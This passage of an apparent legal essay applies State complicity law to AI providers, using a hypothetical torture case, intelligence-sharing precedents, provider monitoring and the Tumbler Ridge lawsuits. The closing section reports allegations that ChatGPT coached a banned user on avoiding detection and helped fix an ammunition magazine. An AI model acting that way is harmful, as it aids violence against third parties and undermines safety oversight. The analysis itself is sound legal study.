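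He accepts wilful blindness only where officials deliberately avoided information that would have made them practically certain. Suppose the head of an intelligence agency tells his staff to stop forwarding reports about a partner's prisons because he fears that the next one will remove his last doubts. He is wilfully blind if it would have done so. If it would have left him with real doubt, reading it would not have given him indirect intent, so refusing to read it can't make him an accomplice. The same test would distinguish an AI provider that deletes customers' requests to protect their privacy from one that deletes them to avoid learning about torture.

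### What the knowledge must be about

"P knew about the torture" could mean several things. P might know that the agency commits wrongs of this kind, that it will torture a particular prisoner, or that it will use P's outputs to do so. P can know one of these without knowing the others.

Milanovic criticises the Commission for confusing knowledge of the wrong with knowledge of how the recipient will use the help. A State may be unsure whether interrogators will torture a man but certain that, if they do, they will use the information it sends. Or it may know that they are torturing him but doubt that they will use its information. Peters relied on how the help would be used when she told the Court that the risk depends on the equipment, and that a batch of helmets or training ammunition might pose none.

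A State that knows the relevant facts can't defend itself by saying that it didn't know the law or that it believed the act was lawful.

It is harder to say how precisely an accomplice must foresee the wrong. The criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in *Orić* that an accomplice must know the general type and nature of the crimes, but need not foresee their place, time and number. Milanovic sees no reason to require more when a State is the accomplice.

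When a model produces many outputs, its provider may be practically certain that some will lead to harm without knowing which ones. Suppose P learns that the agency tortures one in twenty of the people it finds with D's program, and expects its model to locate 200 more people this year. Each person's chance of being tortured is 5%, which is far from practical certainty. But if the cases are independent, the chance that the agency tortures at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Under the approach in *Orić*, P's practical certainty that someone will be tortured would satisfy the knowledge requirement, even though P can't predict who. That seems right, because otherwise an accomplice could protect itself by supplying so many names that it couldn't guess which people would be harmed.

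By the same arithmetic, a company that sells millions of kitchen knives can be practically certain that somebody will stab someone with one of them, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes the company an accomplice. Knowledge therefore has to concern a particular recipient if it is to distinguish an accomplice from any large seller. P knows who its customer is and, in the reports variant, which agency uses the customer's program. A developer that has published its model's weights may know only that someone is misusing them.

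### Awareness of a risk

States usually know only that a partner might misuse their help, and they can't find out by checking whether it will. On Milanovic's reading, Article 16 doesn't make them responsible if they help anyway. He thinks a general rule shouldn't hold States responsible for taking that risk, because it would then also cover States that took a chance on a partner's compliance with an investment treaty.

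He argues for a lower standard when the wrong is a serious violation of human rights law or humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). In the Geneva Conventions, States promise to "respect and to ensure respect" for the rules of war, which he takes to include a duty not to help others break them. The fault required could then vary with the seriousness of the violation. Practical certainty may be the right test when a State's help contributes to prisoners of war being denied sport, but when it contributes to torture, it should be enough that the State knew of the risk and helped anyway.

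A mere possibility of misuse isn't enough, because someone could misuse almost any aid. Milanovic is confident that a State should be responsible if it thought the misuse likely, and he would probably also include a clear or substantial risk. The State is an accomplice only if the recipient then commits the violation and the help contributes to it. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, by contrast, a State can breach the treaty by authorising a dangerous export, even if nobody ever uses the weapons.

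Human rights treaties don't expressly prohibit complicity. Milanovic thinks a prohibition follows from the duty to respect human rights, but courts have decided few cases on this question, and it is unclear how far the duty covers help with abuses committed abroad.

A State whose officials see a risk and proceed has made a choice about it, while one whose officials should have seen the risk but didn't may only have been careless. Milanovic's argument concerns risks that officials saw, though he doesn't exclude a stricter rule in particular situations.

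Germany rejects much of this. Peters told the Court that the Geneva Conventions contain no duty to refrain from giving military support to a State in an armed conflict. Even on the broadest plausible reading, she argued, they require only that a State properly assess the risk before an export. The lower standard is therefore far from settled law, but it could decide whether P is an accomplice. If the reports about the agency were credible but patchy, P might see a substantial risk of torture without being practically certain of it. P would then not be an accomplice by analogy with Article 16, but it could be under the lower standard.

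### Whose knowledge counts

A State has no mind, so Milanovic treats "the State knew" as shorthand for "someone acting on the State's behalf knew." That person's rank doesn't matter. If a junior intelligence officer passes on information knowing that a partner will use it for torture, the State is responsible even if the officer's superiors didn't know or had forbidden it. A court doesn't have to identify the officer by name. But the knowledge must generally belong to the people who decide on the help or provide it, so it generally isn't enough that a diplomat who did neither had read about the torture.

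The law also attributes people's knowledge to companies, though national rules differ on whose knowledge counts. In two English cases that Milanovic cites, from 1915 and 1971, the House of Lords looked for a company's "directing mind" or the people its constitution entrusted with its powers. Suppose an employee who manages D's account at P reads a report of torture, tells nobody and renews the service. The employee's knowledge would count as P's under the rule for States, but under the rule in the English cases, P might not be treated as knowing until the report reached its senior managers.

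Knowledge may also be split between people. One employee at P knows that the agency tortures prisoners, and another knows that D's program sends the agency their locations, but neither knows both facts. Milanovic regards this as a major difficulty for States too, because parts of a government often don't share what they know. If a court combined the two employees' knowledge, it would find that P knew something no one at P knew, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an organisation's knowledge is simply that of its people. But if the court refused, organisations would benefit from poor communication. Wilful blindness solves the problem only where someone deliberately kept the employees apart.

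### Serbia and the genocide at Srebrenica

The leading judgment on these questions is the International Court of Justice's 2007 ruling on the killings at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Bosnian Muslim men and boys in July 1995. The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, whose responsibility later passed to Serbia, had given these forces money and military aid. Bosnia sued under the Genocide Convention, which prohibits both genocide and complicity in it.

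The killers had used some of Belgrade's aid, so the main obstacle to finding Serbia complicit was knowledge. Killing is genocide only if the killers intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part, and the Court held that an accomplice must "at the least" know that the principal has that intent. As Milanovic recounts, there was no evidence that the authorities in Belgrade had been "clearly aware" that genocide was under way or about to begin. The Bosnian Serbs had decided on it only shortly before they carried it out. The Court therefore found that Serbia was not complicit, without needing to decide whether an accomplice must also share the intent.

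The result depended on the Court's requirement that Belgrade know of the genocidal intent. A general awareness of atrocities was not enough, because a government can know that the forces it supplies are brutal, and even that they kill civilians, without knowing that they have decided to destroy a group.

Serbia still lost on another claim, that it had breached its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide. A State must act as soon as it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. It doesn't have to succeed, but it must use all means reasonably available to it, and a State with close links to the likely killers has more means available. Serbia had such links and knew or should have known of the serious risk, but it failed to exercise due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps against a harm one knows of or should foresee. The Court added that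 a State is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place, although the duty to act begins earlier.

So Serbia had known more than enough to have a duty to act, though too little to be an accomplice. Milanovic suspects that the duty to prevent made it easier for the Court to be strict about complicity, since Serbia would not escape responsibility altogether. Without such a duty, judges might be more willing to find complicity on weaker evidence of knowledge. The judgment also doesn't settle the main disagreement about Article 16, which is whether knowledge is enough for complicity. Belgrade didn't know about the genocidal plan, so the Court never had to decide.

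### Nicaragua v. Germany

A pending case before the same court could answer that question. On 1 March 2024, Nicaragua sued Germany for failing to prevent an alleged genocide against the Palestinian people and for contributing to it (Talmon, *Nicaragua v. Germany*, 2025). Nicaragua claimed that Germany supported Israel "fully aware" that Israel would use military equipment to commit grave breaches of international law (quoted in *Corroded Monetary Gold (Part II)*, Opinio Juris, 2024). In April 2024, the Court declined to order emergency measures against Germany but reminded all States of their obligations when they supply arms to parties to a conflict.

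Germany then raised preliminary objections, which are arguments for ending a case before the judges consider whether the defendant did anything wrong. The hearings on them finished on 10 September 2026, according to *Schrödinger's Breach* (McIntyre, 2026), and the Court has yet to rule. Germany argues, among other things, that the two States had no legal dispute when Nicaragua sued and that some claims concern events before it accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 2008. The objection that matters most for the law of complicity concerns Israel, which is not a party to the case. Germany invokes the rule against judging an absent State, which comes from the 1954 *Monetary Gold* case. Albania's legal interests would have been "the very subject-matter" of the decision in that case.

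Nicaragua's lawyer Alain Pellet answered this on 8 September (United Nations 2026, automatic transcript). He argued that the judges did not need to rule on Israel's responsibility, because Germany's duty to prevent genocide arises from a serious risk of it, whatever Germany intended. He added that the Court and other bodies had already established that Israel was violating international law, so the judges could take this as given.

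Pellet's emphasis on prevention may keep the case from being dismissed, but it also draws attention away from complicity. A Verfassungsblog (2024) analysis explains that the *Monetary Gold* rule would bar Nicaragua's claims only to the extent that Israel's legal position is their very subject matter. The Court might therefore dismiss the complicity claims and keep those about prevention. It would then ask what Germany should have known and done, and could avoid ruling on the fault standard in Article 16.

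Even if the complicity claims survive, the Court could again avoid choosing between the standards. If it found that Germany did not know enough, Germany would win under either one, as Serbia did. The Court would have to choose only if it found that Germany knew how Israel would use its help but did not want that result.

The facts alleged would suit such a ruling. According to the United Nations transcript, Nicaragua told the Court that Germany had licensed about €1.15 billion of military exports to Israel between April 2024 and June 2026, while people around the world could watch the destruction of Gaza. Germany replies that it checks each export, has Israel's assurances about how the equipment will be used, and has pressed Israel to obey the law. If the judges accepted both accounts, they would have to decide whether a State can be an accomplice when it knows what its help will do but sincerely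 objects to it.

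## How States apply the rule to shared intelligence

Nicaragua's case against Germany is largely about weapons. The nearest precedent for an AI provider, which supplies information, is intelligence sharing, in which one government gives another a name, a location or a list of questions and then has little control over how it is used. Governments mostly decide what to share in secret, but enough is public about two episodes to show how the rule works in practice.

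### Why information differs from weapons

A State that regrets selling fighter aircraft can refuse to send spare parts, but it has no similar leverage after sharing an address because, as Milanovic points out, recipients can't unlearn what they have read.

Partners that receive intelligence are also very likely to use it. A partner might leave rifles in a warehouse, but Milanovic thinks a partner intent on torture will invariably use intelligence relevant to that torture. A supplier that is practically certain of the torture can therefore hardly doubt that its intelligence will contribute, so it mainly has to judge what its partner intends.

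For the same reason, conditions on use are hard to enforce. An interrogator who has read a file and promised not to rely on it still knows which questions to ask, and an outsider can't tell what prompted those questions. Milanovic concludes that safeguards attached to the intelligence are less likely to work, although a supplier can restrict access to trusted officials or add technical controls.

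Some information goes out of date quickly. A boat's position may be useless to a pilot the next day, so a State that stops sending positions soon stops contributing to attacks, even though it can't take back the ones it has already sent. Other information, such as the names of a prisoner's children, stays useful for years.

Milanovic sees no principled reason to assess the risk of misuse differently for intelligence than for arms. He cites the International Committee of the Red Cross, which advises arms exporters to consider the recipient's record, its formal commitments and its ability to control how its forces use the weapons. He thinks the record usually matters most.

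### British intelligence and the detainees

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States and other partners of the United Kingdom held and interrogated terrorist suspects, often brutally. The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee investigated what British personnel had done and reported in 2018. As Milanovic recounts, the Committee found 232 cases between 2001 and 2010 in which British personnel continued to supply questions or intelligence although they knew or suspected mistreatment or, in the Committee's view, should have suspected it. In 28 other cases, the agencies suggested, planned or agreed to rendition operations, transfers of suspects between countries outside normal legal procedures. In another 22, they provided intelligence that enabled a rendition operation.

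The 232 cases can't all be counted as proven complicity, because the Committee included cases in which officers only should have been suspicious. On Milanovic's reading, that is too little for Article 16. The figure also doesn't show how much each question or report contributed to the mistreatment, though a question could easily contribute by giving interrogators a reason to continue until the prisoner answers.

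Milanovic accepts that officials deciding individual cases early on may not have known how the prisoners would be treated, or may have hoped that precautions would protect them. He thinks neither explanation was believable once a pattern had emerged. The Committee pointed to a high-level CIA briefing in September 2001, cases that British officers reported to their managers in January 2002, and press coverage of torture that January and February. It found it "difficult to comprehend" how senior officials had missed the pattern. It suspected that the agencies might have deliberately ignored it to protect the relationship, but found no "smoking gun" showing that this was their policy.

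An invented example shows how quickly an officer can gain knowledge from a pattern of abuse. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 10% chance that a partner is routinely abusive and mistreats 80% of its prisoners, and a 90% chance that it mistreats only 5%. The officer then learns how the partner treated a few prisoners chosen at random. Each case of mistreatment is 16 times as likely if the partner is routinely abusive (80% divided by 5%). If the first prisoner was mistreated, the chance that the partner is routinely abusive rises from 10% to 64%. If the second was also mistreated, it rises to 97%, and if the third was too, it rises to 99.8%.

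The officer now knows what sort of partner this is, but still can't be practically certain that it will mistreat the next prisoner, because the chance is only about 80%. In the American intelligence standards that Milanovic reproduces, "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. However, the chance that the partner mistreats at least one of the next five prisoners is above 99%, which is enough under the approach in *Orić*. These figures assume a random sample. Three reports of abuse are much weaker evidence if they come from among thousands of prisoners and nobody reports good treatment.

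Governments can review a partner's record and still resist this reasoning by treating each incident separately. In 2019, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales reviewed British arms exports to Saudi Arabia, whose air campaign in Yemen had killed many civilians. It held that the minister had acted irrationally in finding no clear risk of serious violations without first trying to determine whether Saudi Arabia had already committed any. The government then reassessed the record and concluded that any violations had been isolated incidents, a conclusion Milanovic calls dubious.

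### The boat strikes

For years, the United Kingdom helped the United States find boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean. The UK sent intelligence to a multinational task force in Florida, and the US Coast Guard stopped the boats, detained their crews and seized the drugs. On 2 September 2025, the US military instead destroyed a boat, killing 11 people, and it has continued to attack others.

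Bertrand (2025), in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*, reported for CNN that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected boats more than a month earlier. Her anonymous sources said British officials considered the strikes illegal and did not want to be complicit in them. They also said Canada would keep working with the Coast Guard but had told Washington not to use Canadian intelligence to target boats. Colombia publicly suspended sharing until the strikes ended, and the Netherlands reportedly limited its own. Between August and October, the US changed how it used boats' positions, although the kind of information and the recipient stayed the same.

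In Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*, published in November 2025, Michael Schmitt, Marko Milanovic and Ryan Goodman applied the law of complicity to these facts. They readily found that shared intelligence could contribute to the strikes, because the United States could use a boat's position to attack it. They also found that a State sharing intelligence was bound by the same obligation as the United States, since customary law prohibits every State from killing arbitrarily. They argued that the United States had carried out 20 strikes and openly promised more, so no State sharing intelligence with it, especially about boats or drug cartels in the Caribbean, could plausibly claim ignorance.

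Twenty strikes are strong evidence that more will follow, but weaker evidence that any single tip will lead to one, because the Coast Guard might use the tip to make an arrest instead. A State that regularly supplies boat positions can still expect the military to use some of them in strikes. A State that passes one tip to the Coast Guard for an arrest has a better defence under Article 16, but it might still be responsible under Milanovic's lower, risk-based standard if the military used that tip to kill someone.

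Basmaci and Chappell argue in *On Notice* that suppliers at least should have known. That is easier to prove than actual knowledge, but as Milanovic reads the rule, it is again not enough. The strikes were so public that the difference between what suppliers knew and what they should have known may not matter here. It would matter much more if the United States had kept the strikes secret.

### The American position and the disputed report

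The US government maintains that the strikes are lawful. It told Congress that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the people on the boats are combatants. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has supported this position in a classified opinion. If the position is correct, the United States may attack the cartels' fighters under the law of armed conflict, and a State that helps with a lawful attack is not complicit.

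Schmitt, Milanovic and Goodman reply that an armed conflict with a private group requires intense, protracted violence, and that the group must have organised armed forces. Drug trafficking is not armed violence, and the targeted groups do not appear to have such forces. Without an armed conflict, human rights law permits lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life or a similarly grave danger. The Coast Guard has long stopped boats and arrested their crews, which suggests that killing them is unnecessary.

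The British government told the House of Lords that the lawfulness of the strikes was "a matter for the United States", according to a debate on Westminster Brief. That answer may have been diplomatic, but a supplier that knows the facts can't defend itself by relying on an American legal opinion that proves wrong.

The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called the CNN report "false" without explaining why. Britain neither confirmed nor denied it. On 11 December 2025, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the Lords that intelligence frameworks with the United States and other close allies continued, but declined to discuss details (Parallel Parliament, 2025). His answer is consistent with the report, because existing frameworks could continue while Britain withheld one kind of intelligence. The evidence for the British suspension still comes mostly from anonymous sources, so it is hard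 to know how much intelligence Britain withheld.

It is also weak evidence of what States think the law requires, since Schmitt, Milanovic and Goodman acknowledge that governments may have acted out of prudence. Governments sometimes threaten to cut off intelligence to influence a partner rather than to avoid complicity. For example, *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine* (The New Voice of Ukraine, October 2026) relayed a report that Washington might cut off intelligence unless Ukraine stopped striking Russian energy sites.

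### What has happened since

By 4 October 2026, 70 US strikes on alleged drug boats had killed at least 235 people, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *US military says latest strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in the Caribbean* (2026). After another strike on 5 December, the death toll was at least 248, according to the same newspaper's *US military kills two in strike on alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026).

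A partner that withdraws can't assume that nobody will take its place, because other governments have offered help. Basmaci and Chappell report that the Dominican Republic confirmed its cooperation and helped locate a speedboat during one of the strikes. In 2026, the United States formed a coalition with 16 other countries to put military pressure on cartels, and President Trump asked its members to "just tell us where they are". Some members have condemned the boat strikes, so membership alone does not show that a country contributes to them.

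Britain's separation from the campaign is also incomplete. In February 2026, the government told the Lords that a Royal Navy ship was still supporting counter-trafficking operations coordinated by the US-led task force, according to a debate on Westminster Brief. The Ministry of Defence has since confirmed that Royal Navy personnel served on American warships in the Caribbean between September and December 2025. AOAV's *UK military personnel served on US warships in Caribbean during strikes* notes that this doesn't establish British involvement in any attack. The ministry has refused to name the ships or describe the sailors' roles.

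### Assurances, limits, approval and suspension

A State that wants to keep cooperating with a risky partner can ask for a written assurance. In 2012, the European Court of Human Rights considered such assurances in the case of Abu Qatada, whom Britain wanted to deport to Jordan. As Milanovic summarises the judgment, an assurance should be specific and come from someone with enough authority to give it. A court should also consider whether anyone can verify the assurance and whether the State giving it has kept earlier ones, because assurances that a partner repeatedly breaks are worth very little.

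Suppliers also limit what the recipient may do with intelligence. Services mark documents with the countries allowed to see them, and under "originator control" the service that produced a document decides who else may have it. Just Security's *The Quiet Rebalance in Transatlantic Intelligence* describes such limits as routine. Suppliers can also share less. In the essay *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations* (2021), Milanovic recalls that during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, US forces gave the Taliban reduced versions of threat reports, with enough information to search for attackers but not everything the Americans knew.

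Germany's Constitutional Court allows the country's foreign intelligence service to share information only if it appears certain that the recipient won't use the information for political persecution or inhuman treatment. Recipients must in principle also agree to provide information so that Germany can monitor whether they respect human rights.

British rules require officials to refer a decision about detainees to a minister when a serious risk emerges. An internal Ministry of Defence document from 2019 told staff not to share intelligence in such cases "unless ministers agree that the potential benefits justify accepting the risk". Ministers acknowledged in evidence to the Intelligence and Security Committee that they could not lawfully approve sharing if they knew or believed that torture would follow. Referral makes the detainee safer only if the minister refuses or attaches effective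 conditions, but it ensures that a senior person considers the risk and leaves a record that the government knew about it.

Milanovic says such precautions can affect responsibility in two ways. They might stop the help from contributing to the wrong, but he thinks this will be rare. More often, they lower the probability the supplier assigns to the wrong when deciding whether to help. Suppose an official is 98% sure that a partner will use a report for torture, and a credible assurance lowers this to 70%. The official is no longer practically certain, so the supplier would not be responsible under Article 16. Under the risk-based standard, 70% is still far too high, and the supplier must find a better safeguard or stop sharing.

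The precautions have to work in practice. British and American training for Saudi forces did not end the apparent violations in Yemen. A supplier may have honestly believed an assurance that later fails, but if the belief was unreasonable, a court can infer that the assurance was a sham. Taking precautions also shows that the supplier saw some risk, which makes it harder to claim ignorance later. Schmitt, Milanovic and Goodman doubt that diplomatic assurances would lower the risk enough in the case of the boat strikes, since the United States had openly announced what it would do.

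Governments also consider the harm that might follow if they stop sharing intelligence, since intelligence that leads to a prisoner's torture may also prevent a bombing. Milanovic thinks the law allows little or no such balancing when a supplier sees a risk of serious violations that its precautions can't reduce enough, because almost any government could claim that its cooperation would save more lives in the long run.

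That leaves suspension, which can be narrow. A State can withhold boat positions while continuing to share intelligence about terrorism. Suspension prevents new contributions but can't undo earlier ones, and a partner may still be using intelligence it already has.

### From intelligence services to AI providers

In the running case, the agency can't unlearn an address that came from P's model, and if it is intent on torture, it will probably use the address. P therefore can't rely much on doubts about whether the agency will use the outputs. Reports of abuse would change P's position much as they changed Britain's. One report about one prisoner might leave P in honest doubt, but a dozen credible reports about people the agency found with D's program would be much harder to explain away.

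Assurances work less well for P, because D can promise that nobody will use its program for torture but doesn't run the prisons. Under the criteria in the Abu Qatada case, P would need a promise from someone with authority over the interrogators and a way to check that it was kept. Some AI companies set contractual limits for military customers, but P has no contract with the agency. P could more easily copy the narrow suspension by refusing requests to locate people while still letting D's staff use the model for emails.

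P would also need to be careful about helping the agency improve. Milanovic warns that a State that tries to protect civilians by joining in a partner's targeting decisions may end up assisting the partner's wrongs. If P's engineers adapted the model so that the agency detained fewer people by mistake, they would also make the agency better at finding the people it wanted to torture.

States and P differ mainly in how they make their choices. An intelligence officer can read a report before sending it, ask why the partner wants it and refer the decision to a minister. P's model answers D's requests automatically, and having an employee approve every output would make the service too slow for most customers. P's staff instead decide whether to accept D as a customer, which uses to allow and whether to continue after the reports arrive. Their knowledge when they make those decisions therefore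 matters more than whether anyone saw a particular address.

States don't always choose each item they share either. In *Big Brother Watch* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights noted that some give their partners direct access to their systems. For transfers of intercepted communications, the Court required clear rules in domestic law, safeguards by the recipient and independent control, but not necessarily an assurance before every transfer. Direct access is the closest that State practice comes to a hosted AI service. Even then, officials can remove a dissident's address from a database before they open it to a partner. P's model produces its answer only after the request arrives, so P has to decide in advance which kinds of request the model will refuse.

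## What an AI provider knows about how its model is used

P's staff can learn about D from seven sources: customer checks, D's stated purpose, automated classifiers, stored logs, human review, reports from outsiders, and the misuse reports that AI companies publish. Some of these sources show what the model does for D and others show what the agency does to people, and P is an accomplice only if someone on its staff knows both.

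### Customer checks and stated purposes

A customer check identifies the buyer. Someone who opens a chatbot account may give little more than an email address, while a business signs a contract and pays invoices. From a basic check on D, P would learn that D is a real company that sells software to public bodies. A more careful check might reveal that the security agency is one of D's clients, but it wouldn't show what happens in the agency's cells.

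People can also get around these checks by coming back under another name. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, but the shooter used a second account. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company has a system for spotting people who return after a ban. However, OpenAI discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

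Customers also say what they want the model for. D might write "public safety analytics", which is true but so vague that P learns almost nothing from it. The statement becomes useful if D later does something different. For example, if D said it would summarise documents and then sends thousands of requests to locate people, P has a reason to ask questions. A customer's lie can also help P's defence, because a supplier who believed a convincing lie didn't know the truth.

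### Classifiers and logs

A classifier is a program that scores each exchange for signs of forbidden use and can block it or flag it for a person to read. It can check every request, which no staff could do, but its score depends only on the text. A request to work out where a phone's owner sleeps looks much the same whether the police want to find a lost hiker or a dissident. Classifiers are probably better at catching a violent individual than an abusive agency, because people using a chatbot often write about their feelings and plans, whereas D's program sends phone records.

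When new information changes the meaning of an old request, a provider's staff can go back to it only if the provider has kept it. In March 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the police, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

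On Milanovic's account of States, an organisation knows something only if a person acting for it does. Applied to a host, this means that it doesn't know what a customer typed merely because its software processed the text. If courts counted that processing as knowledge, every host would know everything its customers had ever typed, and the knowledge condition would exclude almost nobody. But if only a person's knowledge counts, companies would know less when they replaced staff with software. If a customer tells a shop assistant that he wants a knife to kill his brother, the shop has an employee who knows, but it may not if he types the same thing to the shop's chatbot. Unread logs are better treated as evidence of what a company could easily have found out, which matters for negligence but falls short of the knowledge that Article 16 requires.

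### Why a flag is not knowledge

Suppose P's customers send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. P's classifier catches 99 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000 false alarms. Of the roughly 1,099 requests it flags, then, only about 9% are harmful.

An employee who knows only that the classifier flagged a request should therefore think the request is probably harmless. The flag is still useful because it raises the chance of harm from 0.01% to 9%. For 95% of flags to be correct, the classifier could make only about five false alarms in the million requests.

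Several flags on one account are stronger evidence than one, but false alarms aren't random. A crime novelist may set off the same classifier in every chapter. If false alarms were random, a customer who sent 50 harmless requests would have about a 5% chance of setting off at least one and only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of setting off three or more. The chance of repeated false alarms is higher for someone like the novelist. Repeated flags are a good reason for someone to read the account, but P can't know from the flags alone what that person will find.

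### What human review adds

A reviewer can read the whole conversation, compare it with earlier ones and find out who the customer is. Suppose P's reviewers confirm 95% of the harmful requests that reach them and 5% of the harmless ones. They would confirm 94 of the 99 harmful requests and 50 of the 1,000 harmless ones, so 65% of the confirmed requests (94 out of 144) would be harmful. If a second reviewer with the same accuracy checked those 144, 97% of the requests confirmed twice would be harmful.

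The second step assumes that the reviewers make unrelated mistakes, but both would be reading the same ambiguous text and might misread it in the same way. P would often learn more by asking the customer for an explanation or finding a source outside the conversation.

Reviewing the 1,099 flags at five minutes each would also take about 92 hours. At the same error rates, reviewing the flags from 100 million requests would take more than 9,000 hours, so a large provider has to choose which flags its staff read.

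A provider can be sure that a customer broke its rules and still have little idea whether that person will hurt anyone, so banning the customer doesn't prove that the provider knew about a coming crime. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI's reviewers considered both whether the Tumbler Ridge shooter had broken the company's usage policies and whether to refer the account to the police.

### Reports from outside

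Victims, journalists, researchers and lawyers can tell a provider what happened to people, which its logs usually don't show. In April 2026, a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe applied to a San Francisco court for an urgent temporary order (*Ex Parte Application for TRO*, 2026). She asked the court to bar OpenAI from giving a particular ChatGPT user access to its products, and to make the company ensure that he had not opened new accounts. After such a request, the company knows whose logs to read and can't later say that nobody had pointed him out, even though the request doesn't prove what he did.

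Outside reports often leave out the connection to the provider. A human rights group that interviews former prisoners may learn that officers used "a computer program" to find them, but not hear of D or P. Someone at P would have to match the report to a customer.

Several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish reports on misuse they have detected. If P published a case study about D, P could hardly deny knowing the facts in it. A rival's report is weaker evidence against P, because it may show only that security agencies use AI to find dissidents. P would know about D from a rival's report only if it named D or gave enough detail for P's staff to recognise D.

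### When the provider sees less

All this assumes that P hosts the model and keeps records. The table shows how much of each source remains under other arrangements.

| Source of knowledge | Hosted, but no data kept | Customer's own or classified system | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Unaffected | Thorough on the buyer, less so on the end user | Usually none |
| Stated purpose | Unaffected | In the contract, often in general terms | At most, acceptance of a licence |
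| Classifiers | Can run before deletion | Only if the customer runs them and shares the results | None the user can't remove |
| Logs | None, or flagged exchanges only | On the customer's machines | None |
| Human review | Only of what the provider sets aside | Only with the customer's permission | None |
| Outside reports | Arrive, but with few records to check them against | Rare if the use is secret | Seldom identify the user |
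| Threat reports | Contain less detail | Contain little or nothing | Rely on public traces and other services |

Some providers will agree to delete a business customer's requests after answering them. A hospital or a law firm has good reasons to want this. If P has such an agreement with D and later receives a report about D, P can't check the report against past requests, but it can ask D for D's own records or start keeping new requests.

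When a government customer uses the model on classified systems, P may know the customer very well and still know little about any particular use. Secrecy also keeps out the journalists and former prisoners who might have told P about abuse. Any of P's engineers with security clearance may learn what the customer is doing but be forbidden to tell the managers who decide whether to renew the contract.

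A developer that offers its model's weights for download learns most of what it knows before release. The law firm Lieff Cabraser has announced an amended lawsuit that names Stability AI. The plaintiffs allege that the company trained models on child sexual abuse material and released their weights openly without adequate safeguards, and that other developers then built "nudify" apps on them. Unlike the cases about chatbot users, this one has separate deployers between the developer and the victims. The allegations concern how Stability AI made and released its models, which it could have known without monitoring anyone, but they don't show that it knew who would build the apps.

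### When declining to look becomes wilful blindness

A provider that leaves most of its flags unread because there are too many to read isn't deliberately avoiding the truth, so it isn't wilfully blind. But suppose P's manager for D receives a first report of torture, then switches D to a plan that stores nothing and tells staff not to open further letters from human rights groups. The timing of these changes, and the fact that the manager made them for only one customer, are evidence that the manager was deliberately avoiding the truth.

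On Milanovic's test, the information P avoided must also have been enough to make P practically certain. D's logs contain locations and rankings but don't mention torture, so P couldn't have learned of the torture by reading them. P might well have learned of it from the unopened letters. If P already knew about the torture but doubted that D still used P's model to find people, the logs would provide the missing evidence, and refusing to check them could be wilful blindness.

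If P has deleted the logs, nobody may be able to prove what they contained. Requiring such proof would reward P for deleting them thoroughly, but a court would punish ordinary privacy practices if it always assumed that deleted logs would have counted against P. The fairest solution is probably to make that assumption only if P deleted the logs after a warning about the customer in question.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

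Lawsuits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, are the fullest test so far of how an AI company's knowledge affects its liability. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and then herself. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that by September the plaintiffs had brought 37 claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Victims and relatives accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The government of British Columbia is also suing.

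Both sides agree that OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, and that human reviewers then examined it and OpenAI banned her without telling the police. At the time of the shooting, the company said it contacts police only about a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, The Logic reported. O'Leary wrote that the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

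In an amended complaint filed on 8 December 2026, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations Team, which includes specialists in threat assessment and counterterrorism, urged the company to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026)). They claim that OpenAI rejected the recommendation twice, partly out of concern for its reputation and valuation. OpenAI denies this motive and says that Altman was not involved, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Altman apologised in April for the company's failure to alert the police.

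Much of the help the plaintiffs describe came through Van Rootselaar's second account. They allege that she mentioned the ban to ChatGPT and received coaching on avoiding detection. They also say that ChatGPT helped her fix a 3D-printed ammunition magazine and, on the day of the attack, answered a question about the timing of school shootings.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It argues that it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the shooter's conversations selectively, and says that ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of her prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also says that she complained about a newer version of ChatGPT in autumn 2025, and that her use then fell by more than 90% (IT之家,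 *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*, 2026). In September, its lawyers had argued that the cases belong in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

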